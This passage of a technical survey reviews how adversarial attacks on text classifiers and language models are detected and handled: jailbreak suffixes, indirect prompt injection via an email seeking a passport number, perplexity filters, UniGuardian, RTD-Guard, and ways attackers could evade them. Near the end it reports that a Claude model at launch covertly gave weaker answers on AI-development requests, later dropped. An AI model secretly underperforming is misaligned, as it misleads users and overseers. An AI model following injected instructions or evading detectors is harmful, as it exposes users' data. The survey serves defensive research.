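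The defender can recover part of RDE's loss by briefly retraining the classifier on 80 adversarial texts caught earlier. An attacker with full access to the classifier can still evade RDE, but the resulting texts are less grammatical and further from the original in meaning.

### Other signs of a nearby boundary

Several later detectors also exploit the fact that most attacks stop just after the label flips, but they measure it differently.

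*GradMask* (Moon, Joty and Chi, 2022) uses the gradient to choose which words to mask. It measures how strongly each token's vector affects the loss for the predicted label, then masks the one to three tokens with the strongest effect. The detection score is the square of the resulting change in the classifier's confidence. For RoBERTa on IMDb under the BAE attack, GradMask reached an AUC of 95.2%, compared with 66.6% for FGWS.

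Moon and colleagues also report the share of clean texts that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the attacks. For GradMask on IMDb, this was between 6.7% and 9.8%, depending on the attack. On SST-2 under BAE, it was 61.7%. In another test, they restricted the attacks to frequent words and found that the attacks could still succeed, which supports the earlier doubts about relying on word rarity.

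UAPAD, from Gao, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection*, adds the same vector $\delta$ to the word vectors of every input $x$. It raises an alarm if

$$f(x) \neq f(x + w\delta)$$

where $w$ sets the strength, 0.5 in their tests. The vector is a numerical counterpart to the universal trigger: an optimiser has chosen it to change as many predictions as possible. At moderate strength, clean texts mostly keep their labels, while adversarial texts, being closer to the boundary, tend to lose them. Gao and colleagues compute $\delta$ from unrelated sentences, so a defender needs neither the classifier's training data nor any adversarial examples. The new label is a poor guide to the original one when there are several classes, because the vector pushes most texts towards the same class.

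Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples through Sharpness of Loss Landscape*, measure how steeply the loss rises around the input. If $y^*$ is the predicted label and $x_0$ the input's word vectors, they search for

$$\max_{\|x - x_0\| \le \epsilon} \ell(x, y^*)$$

which is the highest loss for that label within a small distance $\epsilon$. A small step from an adversarial text can lead back across the boundary, so the loss rises sharply. Around a clean text it rises more slowly. The search shortens its steps as it nears a maximum and stops at the same level of convergence for each text, since otherwise the maxima would not be comparable.

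*CASN* (Bao, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to estimate the "score", meaning the gradient $\nabla_h \log p(h)$, where $p$ is the distribution of clean texts' features $h$. The gradient gives the direction in which clean texts become more common. CASN moves the features of each incoming text along it in many small, slightly noisy steps and measures how far they drift. Adversarial texts drift further than clean ones. On IMDb and AG News, AUC was above 99% for most attacks, but checking 3,000 texts took about an hour. A network trained on IMDb worked poorly on AG News, with an AUC between 46.8% and 74.9%.

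Other detectors replace words and observe the effect. Wang and colleagues argue that the substitutions in an attack depend on one another, so swapping random words for synonyms breaks the combination. In *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hide words and have a language model fill them in. Doing this for every word is slow, so they use gradients to skip the words that matter little to the classifier.

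### Tests with the same name and different contents

It is easy to misread comparisons between these detectors, because "Scenario 1" and "Scenario 2" do not always refer to the same tests.

| Researchers | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Yoo and colleagues | Successful attacks, clean texts from another sample | Successful attacks, clean texts from the same sample |
| Gao and colleagues | Successful attacks | Successful and failed attacks |
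| Bao, Zheng and colleagues | Successful and failed attacks | Successful attacks |

Whether a test includes failed attacks can change the results considerably. UAPAD distinguished TextFooler attacks on AG News from clean items with 95.8% accuracy when the test contained only successful attacks, but 88.6% when it also contained failed ones.

It may also explain a large disagreement about the stricter TextFooler. On AG News, RDE has an AUC of 97.5% against this attack in its designers' tests but 67.0% in those of Zheng and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues' scores against this attack for DISP, FGWS, RDE and the plain Gaussian detector, on both AG News and SST-2, are identical to those Bao, Zheng and colleagues report for a test that includes failed attacks. The attack succeeds on only about 5% of AG News items, so nearly all the "adversarial" texts in such a test are still classified correctly.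 The sharpness detector's AUC of 72.8% in Zheng and colleagues' tests is therefore weak evidence that it misses successful attacks.

### GPS: measuring how far the text's vector moves

Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS), which Tuck and Verma presented at the AAAI 2026 conference, hides important words and measures the effect on the classifier's internal representation of the text. It works in five steps.

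1. Average the classifier's final-layer vectors over all the tokens to obtain one vector $e$ for the whole text.
2. Rank the words by importance, using the size of the gradient of the loss at each word.
3. For each of the 20 most important words, hide that word alone and calculate the new vector $\tilde{e}_k$.
4. Calculate the sensitivity of each hidden word, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

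$$s_k = 1 - \frac{e \cdot \tilde{e}_k}{\|e\| \, \|\tilde{e}_k\|}$$

5. Pass the sensitivities and importance scores, in the order of the text, to a small LSTM trained to distinguish adversarial texts from clean ones.

Tuck and Verma tested GPS in 18 settings, combining three datasets (IMDb, AG News and Yelp), two victim classifiers (RoBERTa and the related DeBERTa) and three attacks. TextFooler and BERT-Attack replace words, while DeepWordBug changes letters. Hiding a word moved the vector about 1.9 times as far in adversarial texts as in clean ones, whether the word was among those with the largest gradients (1.93) or chosen at random (1.88), so the instability affects the whole text, not only the words that the attacker changed.

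Choosing the right words still matters a lot for detection. The table shows the published accuracies, in percent, averaged over the settings for each type of attack.

| Detector | Attacks that replace words (12 settings) | DeepWordBug (6 settings) |
|---|---|---|
| GPS, random words | 74.6 | 83.4 |
| TextShield, rebuilt | 83.6 | 85.4 |
| Sharpness | 86.0 | 84.9 |
| GPS, gradient ranking | 86.3 | 92.9 |

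When the words are chosen at random, the LSTM no longer gets the importance scores, and 20 words from a long review will usually miss most of the altered ones. By contrast, on Yelp reviews with one to six altered words, the top 20 words in the gradient ranking included more than 80% of the altered ones. GPS itself only raises alarms, but a corrector could use this ranking to decide which words to replace.

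GPS and the sharpness detector perform about equally on attacks that replace words. GPS leads overall because of its results on DeepWordBug, but training on that attack does not carry over well to others. A GPS detector trained on DeepWordBug had an F1 of 94.3% on that attack and only 64.9% on BERT-Attack. GPS transferred much better between datasets, and a detector trained on Yelp lost only half a point on IMDb. Defenders also need access to the classifier's gradients and adversarial texts for training.

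Tuck and Verma could not find official code for TextShield, so they rebuilt it from its published description. Their version had an accuracy between 73.1% and 91.7%, whereas Shen and colleagues had reported F1 scores between 89.9% and 97.5%. The lower figures do not show that the replication failed, because the two studies used different victim classifiers, training data and measures. The rebuilt detector did worst on IMDb, which would make sense if it kept the original's 128-token limit. The comparison covers only detection, so it provides no new evidence about TextShield's corrector.

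### RTD-Guard: finding words that look replaced

In March 2026, Zhu and colleagues presented RTD-Guard, a detector that needs neither adversarial examples nor access to the victim classifier's internals. It uses the discriminator from the language model ELECTRA without further training. ELECTRA's discriminator was trained on a task much like spotting an attack. Another network replaced about 15% of the tokens in a text with plausible alternatives, and the discriminator learned to tell which tokens were replacements.

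1. The discriminator estimates for each token the probability that it is a replacement.
2. RTD-Guard masks the five tokens with the highest probabilities, which turns the text $x$ into $x^m$.
3. The victim classifier processes both texts. If $c$ is the class it predicts for $x$, and $f(x)_c$ the probability it gives to that class, the detection score is

$$S_x = \left( f(x)_c - f(x^m)_c \right)^2$$

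4. RTD-Guard raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold, by default 0.09, which corresponds to a change of 0.3 in the probability.

In one example, an attack replaces "fraud squad chief" with "hoax battalion leiter" in a news item about phishing. BERT's label changes from science and technology (probability 0.97) to world news (0.54). RTD-Guard masks "hoax", "battalion", part of "leiter" and the unaltered word "chief" elsewhere in the item. BERT then gives science and technology a probability of 0.96, which leaves at most 0.04 for world news. The score is therefore at least $(0.54 - 0.04)^2 = 0.25$, well above the threshold.

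GradMask uses the same kind of score but masks the tokens that most influence the prediction. In a clean text, these tend to be the words that carry the meaning, as with TextShield's corrector, whereas the words that ELECTRA scores as most out of place are more often names and rare terms. Zhu and colleagues found that masking more tokens increased GradMask's false alarms and lowered its F1, while RTD-Guard's F1 held steady or improved.

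They tested it on the shared benchmark with BERT as the victim model. The table gives the AUC in percent on AG News and the time in seconds to check 2,444 of its texts. BERT alone classified the same texts in 8.9 seconds.

| Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | Stricter TextFooler | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 88.6 | 86.9 | 66.3 | 65.9 | 123.1 |
| Plain Gaussian | 93.5 | 91.8 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 40.6 |
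| FGWS | 84.2 | 91.0 | 71.6 | 72.9 | 78.3 |
| RDE | 97.1 | 95.6 | 95.3 | 95.4 | 63.9 |
| GradMask | 96.4 | 95.6 | 94.5 | 93.7 | 168.3 |
| WDR | 97.2 | 96.9 | 95.8 | 96.3 | 384.1 |
| RTD-Guard | 98.4 | 98.3 | 97.8 | 97.5 | 35.3 |

RTD-Guard had the highest AUC in 11 of 12 tests on AG News, IMDb and Yelp. The exception was the stricter TextFooler on IMDb, where RDE scored 98.0% and RTD-Guard 96.5%. RTD-Guard's lead over WDR is small, two points on BAE, and depends partly on the size of ELECTRA. The ELECTRA version in the table has 335 million parameters, about three times as many as BERT. With a 14-million-parameter version, RTD-Guard's AUC on BAE was 95.2%, slightly below WDR's.

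The stronger argument for RTD-Guard is that, unlike WDR, it needs no adversarial texts for training and runs the victim classifier only twice, however long the text is. It could therefore protect a classifier available only through a paid online service. FGWS also needs at most two runs, but its AUC is much lower.

The times are less reliable than the AUC figures because they depend on the implementation. FGWS took almost nine times as long as BERT alone in this test, but only 1.3 times as long when Gao and colleagues timed it on IMDb. RDE took seven times as long as BERT alone in this test and 24 times as long in theirs, so it was faster than FGWS in this test but slower in theirs.

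### How realistic the tests are

The attacks in these comparisons date from 2018 to 2020. Reusing them makes results easier to compare, but a detector can do well by recognising patterns that newer attacks may not share. The victim classifiers are also old and small. DeBERTa, the largest in the GPS tests, has 184 million parameters.

The GPS and RTD-Guard tests both leave out SST-2, the dataset on which Yoo and colleagues had found detection hardest. This omission matters particularly for RTD-Guard, because masking five tokens removes a large part of a 16-word sentence, whether or not the sentence has been attacked. Without results on such sentences, its high scores are weak evidence of how well it works on short messages and comments.

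Both sets of tests also use only successful attacks, so they don't measure how many failed attempts the detectors would catch. The results for UAPAD suggest that detectors could catch a noticeably smaller share of these. The tests also use equal numbers of clean and adversarial texts. When attacks are rare, most alarms may be false, as described earlier.

A more serious gap is that neither Tuck and Verma nor Zhu and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the detector. ELECTRA is public, so such an attacker could run the discriminator on each candidate sentence and keep only substitutes that it rates as original. The attacker could also continue past the boundary, as in the RDE tests, until masking five tokens no longer undoes the attack. Either method would probably require more queries or produce clumsier text, but no one has measured how much. RTD-Guard's AUC of 98% therefore applies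 to attackers who do not know about it.

### Whether the masked text gets the right label

Most of these detectors are meant to reject texts, but Bao, Zheng and colleagues also measured how well their method recovered the correct labels. They moved the features of every text towards those of clean texts, then classified the result with BERT's output layer. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | AUC for detection | Accuracy on attacked texts, before | Accuracy on attacked texts, after | Accuracy on clean texts, after |
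|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 99.8 | 4.8 | 8.0 | 92.2 |
| IMDb | 99.8 | 20.8 | 39.3 | 93.9 |
| AG News | 99.9 | 12.8 | 24.5 | 94.4 |

Detection is almost perfect, but at least three-fifths of the attacked texts on every dataset still have the wrong label after denoising. Denoising moves an adversarial text's features far enough for the text to be detected, but usually not far enough to return it to the correct class. On the two-class datasets, ignoring the denoised features and applying the flip rule to every attacked text would be more accurate, at about 95% on SST-2 and 79% on IMDb. A separate table in the paper lists accuracies of 57.0% to 82.2% after denoising but omits the accuracies before it, so the size of that recovery is unknown.

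RTD-Guard looks more promising for correcting labels. In all three adversarial news items that Zhu and colleagues print, masking restores the original class with almost the original confidence. In one, about a cycling race, RTD-Guard masks only five of the 11 altered words, but the probability of "sports" returns to 0.98, compared with 0.99 for the unaltered item.

The masked text also gives a single candidate label, whereas WDR can give a different one for each word it removes. But as with FGWS, an alarm does not guarantee that the label has changed.

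Three chosen examples cannot show how often the recovered label is correct, and Zhu and colleagues report only detection results. They also tested a version that fills the masked positions with ELECTRA's suggestions to produce a complete repaired sentence, but they scored it only as a detector. They could have measured label recovery without any extra runs of BERT, because RTD-Guard already classifies every masked text and the benchmark includes the correct labels.

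## Detection in front of large language models, 2023 to 2026

When BERT classifies a masked news item, it outputs one of a few classes, which RTD-Guard can use as a candidate label. A chatbot writes free text, so there is no list of labels to choose from. The flip rule therefore doesn't apply, and voting is difficult because two good answers rarely use the same words. For a chatbot, the equivalent of recovering the label is correctly answering the request as it would read without the manipulation.

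The correct answer depends on who manipulated the prompt, the text that the model receives. In a jailbreak, the user wants something that the developer has trained the model to refuse, such as instructions for a crime. The model should refuse this request even when it isn't manipulated, so a refusal is the correct answer. In an indirect prompt injection, somebody else hides an instruction in material that the model reads for the user. For example, a user asks for a summary of new emails, and one of them contains an instruction to send the user's passport number to a stranger. The correct answer is the summary. A refusal protects the passport number but leaves the user without the summary.

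### Perplexity filters for optimised suffixes

In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues published a program that finds jailbreak suffixes, strings of about 20 tokens that make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The search is closely related to the one for universal triggers and likewise does not reward grammar or sense, so the suffixes are mostly gibberish with very high perplexity.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) filtered prompts by perplexity. They flagged any prompt whose perplexity was above the highest value in a collection of harmful requests without adversarial suffixes. A second version split the prompt into chunks of ten tokens and flagged it if any chunk was too improbable, so that it could also catch a short strange suffix in a long ordinary request.

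They tested both filters with five small chat models. The suffixes worked on between 4% and 96% of the harmful requests, depending on the model. The plain filter caught all the attacks on four models and 99% on the fifth, and the chunked filter caught all the attacks on all five. When the attack program took the filter into account, almost all its suffixes could pass the plain filter, but only about a fifth passed the chunked one.

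The plain filter also flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions on average. The chunked filter flagged 8.9% on average, with rates from 2.5% to 16.2% across models. If 1% of prompts were attacks and the plain filter caught them all, about six out of seven of its alarms would still be false.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, examined the false alarms more closely. They produced 1,407 prompts with the same attack program and used GPT-2 to compare their perplexity with that of about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Nearly 90% of the attacks scored above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. These were often single words or short phrases, and many contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English.

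A jailbreak suffix follows a complete request, so the whole prompt is fairly long. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on two numbers, perplexity and length. They measured it with F2, a relative of F1 that gives more weight to recall:

$$F_2 = \frac{5 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{4 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The best simple perplexity threshold reached an F2 of 87.2%, and the classifier reached 94.2%. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks in the test set. Its scores imply no more than one or two false alarms among roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts, a far lower rate than any detector described so far. However, it missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, which read like normal text. Leaving them out of the test raised F2 to 99.1%.

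A perplexity filter is much easier to add than DARCY, which plants trapdoors for trigger searches to find, because the filter needs neither retraining nor access to the protected model. But it examines only the text, so it cannot determine whether a strange string affects the model's response, and it cannot detect fluent attacks.

Later tests confirmed that perplexity filters can miss readable attacks. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) attacked Google's Gemini 1.5 models with emails designed to extract a passport number. A perplexity filter set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary emails caught 75% of the gibberish attacks on the smaller model and 69% on the larger one. It caught none of the attacks from two other programs, which write readable instructions.

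*Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* uses the model's next-token probabilities to judge whether each token in a prompt is adversarial, which can show where a suffix begins.

### UniGuardian: masking words and watching the response

*UniGuardian* (Lin, Lao and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's behaviour instead. It applies the idea behind WDR to free text. If a few words control the output, hiding them should change it sharply. The detector works in four steps.

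1. The model writes its response to the full prompt.
2. UniGuardian makes masked copies of the prompt, twice as many as the prompt has words. Each copy hides a few randomly chosen words, about three in a 50-word prompt.
3. The model processes each masked copy followed by the response from step 1. At every token of that response, UniGuardian compares the logits for the masked copy with those for the full prompt.
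4. It checks whether any copy stands out from the rest.

For a response of $k$ tokens, the score of masked copy $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \left( \sigma(L_{i,j}) - \sigma(L_{b,j}) \right)^2$$

where $L_{i,j}$ and $L_{b,j}$ are the logits at token $j$ for the masked copy and the full prompt, and $\sigma$ squeezes each logit into the range from 0 to 1. The suspicion score is the largest $S_i$, measured in standard deviations above the average for that prompt. Comparing copies of the same prompt allows for the fact that some prompts are more sensitive to masking than others. An ordinary question can still score highly if one word determines the answer, which was also WDR's problem with short reviews.

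Lin and colleagues asked large models to classify the sentiment of sentences from SST-2 and the emotion (joy or sadness) of another set of texts. To attack the classification, they added a contrary tag to the text, such as "#Disappointed" after a positive sentence. The table gives AUC in percent for two victim models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters. The perplexity scores do not depend on the victim model.

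| Detector | SST-2, 32B | SST-2, 70B | Emotion, 32B | Emotion, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 62.7 | 62.7 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| Asking a model to judge | 62.1 | 67.7 | 63.9 | 55.8 |
| Granite Guardian | 78.4 | 77.4 | 73.0 | 66.2 |
| UniGuardian | 80.3 | 81.2 | 75.3 | 77.2 |

Perplexity did little better than guessing on the emotion texts, since a hashtag is not unusual in a short message. Asking a model whether to let the prompt through also worked poorly. That method returns only yes or no, which puts it at some disadvantage on a measure that covers all thresholds, but it scored far below UniGuardian. Granite Guardian, a safety classifier from IBM, came much closer to UniGuardian.

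These tests are narrow. Lin and colleagues left out two other datasets, one of open questions and one of text messages to classify as spam or genuine, because the tags fooled the models on less than 1% of those texts. They also left out smaller models, which resisted the attack. They counted only successful attacks and matched them with equal numbers of clean texts. A reader could reasonably take "#Disappointed" as the writer's own verdict, so the model's new answer may not be wrong.

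UniGuardian had the highest AUC in 17 of 20 tests on prompt injections and jailbreaks, though its AUC was mostly between 75% and 90%. The perplexity detector had an AUC of 19% to 33% in these tests, so it usually rated clean prompts as more suspicious than manipulated ones.

Asking a model to judge can work much better when the manipulation has an obvious purpose, such as getting private data sent to a stranger, than when it is a misleading hashtag. Shi and colleagues asked the larger Gemini model whether its input contained a prompt injection, and it recognised at least 98.7% of the passport attacks, with false alarms on 2% of ordinary emails. The result depended heavily on wording. In a separate comparison, detection rates ranged from 22.8% to 81.6% across three descriptions of prompt injection. Shi and colleagues also warn that many defences that do well against fixed attacks fail once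 the attacker adapts.

UniGuardian requires the model's logits, so only someone with access to them, such as the provider, can run it. It can check the prompt while the model writes, which more than halves the running time compared with checking afterwards, but the model still has to process all the masked copies. When UniGuardian raises an alarm, the service is left with the response to the manipulated prompt. The masked copy with the highest score would be a natural starting point for a better response, like the candidate label in WDR, but Lin and colleagues measure only detection.

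### Misspelt prompts: finding the error and restoring the word

Misspellings allow a direct test of recovery, because the researcher knows both the original word and the model's answer to the clean question. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added ordinary typing errors at random, so these prompts are not attacks in the sense used so far. Swapping two neighbouring letters in 10% of the words reduced Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 84.5% to 56.9%. Adding fillers such as "um" had little effect.

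More capable models also made mistakes. With its reasoning mode off, GPT-5.4's accuracy on 100 of the problems fell from 97% to 82%. With reasoning on, it fell from 96% to 73%.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues use three signals to find misspellings without seeing the original text. The first is fragmentation, because a misspelt word often breaks into unfamiliar tokens. If a model stores "problem" as one token but splits "porblem" into three, the number of tokens per character triples. The second is rarity, much as in FGWS. The third is surprisal, which is in effect perplexity for a single token. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that a small language model gives to the token in its context.

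The detector flags a word by majority vote. Its F1 for individual words was between 0.77 and 0.81 across four open models, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 for fragmentation alone. The corrector then replaces each flagged word with the most frequent known word within two single-letter edits. This restored the original word in 67.0% of cases. A more cautious version, which allowed one edit and left the word unchanged if it found no good candidate, restored 69.9%. The false-repair rate, apparently the share of flagged words that had been correct, was 22% to 25%.

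Zhu, Zhang and colleagues tested the four models on GSM8K and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Although the procedure restored two-thirds of the words, accuracy did not improve significantly in any of the eight combinations of model and dataset, and it fell significantly in one. The procedure did no significant damage to clean prompts.

Part of the explanation is that most problems contain several errors. A 40-word problem with 10% of its words misspelt has four. If the corrector fixes each with a probability of 67%, independently of the others, it fixes all four only about 20% of the time. An approximate repair is also less likely to be enough in a mathematics problem than in a film review, where one was often enough to restore the label. A wrong but real word can mislead the model more than an obvious misspelling.

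Numbers are the hardest case. If "14" becomes "41", no dictionary can flag the error because "41" is also an ordinary number, and the rest of the problem may not reveal the right value. Of the problems that the models had solved in clean form, they got 77% wrong when an error changed a number and 33% wrong when the errors left the numbers intact. Giving the models the exact original tokens restored accuracy to its clean level, so they could still do the mathematics, but the corrupted text lacked the information they needed.

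Letting a language model correct the prompt gave inconsistent results. When Llama 3.1 8B repaired prompts with keyboard errors before answering them, it recovered half of the lost accuracy on GSM8K. On BoolQ, its accuracy fell from 73% to 13% because it rewrote parts of the passages that the questions depended on. Repairs by a 70-billion-parameter model recovered all the accuracy lost to keyboard errors on BoolQ but none on the other three tests.

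### What services do after an alarm

The operator of a language-model service can refuse a flagged request, delete the suspect part, rewrite the prompt or pass the request to another model. The table compares the likely outcomes.

| Response | Jailbreak by the user | Instruction hidden in an email | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Correct outcome | No summary | No answer |
| Delete the suspect part | The model judges the plain request | Summary, if the deletion is accurate | Answer, but words may be missing |
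| Rewrite the prompt | The model usually judges the plain request | Summary, if the instruction disappears | Answer, possibly to a slightly different question |
| Use another model | Depends on that model's safeguards | The hidden instruction is still there | Answer, possibly a weaker one |

Refusing a flagged prompt is the simplest response, and it makes sense for jailbreaks if false alarms are rare. Jain and colleagues consider it untenable to refuse one in ten ordinary requests, and suggest sending flagged prompts to other defences or using the alarms to help identify malicious users. For prompt injections, refusal leaves the user's task undone even when the alarm is correct.

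Attack success rates can hide this drawback. Shi and colleagues tested a defence that inserts special markers into an email's text to signal that the model should treat it as data. For one attack program, the markers cut the success rate on the smaller Gemini model from 97.6% to 3%, but the share of empty responses rose from 7.8% to 67.8%. An empty response counts as a successful defence, even though the user asked for a summary. Shi and colleagues suggest replacing it with a default message, which at least lets the user know that something went wrong. They measured the quality of summaries only on emails without attacks.

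If a detector can locate the suspect part of a prompt, deleting that part preserves the task. Deleting a jailbreak's suffix leaves only the harmful request, which the model can refuse as usual. Scoring chunks or tokens could show where to cut, which a single score for the whole prompt can't do. Jain and colleagues did not test deletion.

They tested rewriting by having ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before the protected model received it, which usually removed the suffix. On the chat model Vicuna, the attack's success rate fell from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for the requests without a suffix. On Guanaco it fell from 96% to 33%, against 31% without a suffix. This comparison comes close to measuring restored accuracy, because it shows that the models treated the paraphrased requests much as they would have treated the originals without the suffix. But paraphrasing does not make the responses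 safe. A third model, Alpaca, complied with 95% of the harmful requests without a suffix and with 88% after paraphrasing.

Paraphrasing lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by about 10% for Vicuna and 15% for Guanaco. Jain and colleagues therefore recommend combining it with a detector, as ADFAR does for classifiers, so that most ordinary prompts stay unchanged. Shi and colleagues found no loss of quality when they paraphrased emails before Gemini summarised them. However, attacks written as readable instructions are more likely to keep working after a paraphrase, and one program's attacks still succeeded 36% to 40% of the time.

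After an alarm, a system can pass the prompt unchanged to another model. Anthropic chose this approach when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that the service blocks responses in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and that in most cases a less powerful model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The choice after an alarm is similar to that for the detectors above, but Anthropic's classifiers are a different kind of detector because they look for risky subjects and uses, whether or not anybody has manipulated the text.

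Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the current procedure, which also covers later Fable versions. The classifiers check every request, along with files, search results and anything else the model reads. After an alarm, the service runs the same request on an Opus model, tells the user about the switch and labels the answer with the model's name. If users have turned off switching, the conversation pauses after an alarm, and they can edit the message or send it to another model. Some requests, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning, get no answer from either model. The Opus model may also block the request.

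Developers who build on Claude have to set up the switch themselves. If they don't, they receive a refusal that names the classifier that caused it, according to Anthropic's developer guide.

When an alarm is false, switching to another model preserves the user's task much better than a refusal does. This matters in practice because Anthropic acknowledges false positives and describes the safeguards as intentionally broad. However, the second model gives a weaker answer. In the system card, its safety report on the model, Anthropic states that Fable 5 performs similarly to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks because the classifiers so often trigger a switch to Opus 4.8. Switching models also does not undo a manipulation. If a file contains a hidden instruction, the second model receives it too, and an optimised suffix found on one model can also work on others.

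At launch, Anthropic handled requests about developing advanced language models differently. Fable 5 deliberately gave weaker answers to them without telling the user. Someone whose harmless request had set off the classifier would therefore have had no reason to rephrase it or try another model. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the company dropped the policy after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, quotes Anthropic's announcement that these requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8 as well. He welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to stop blocking such requests.
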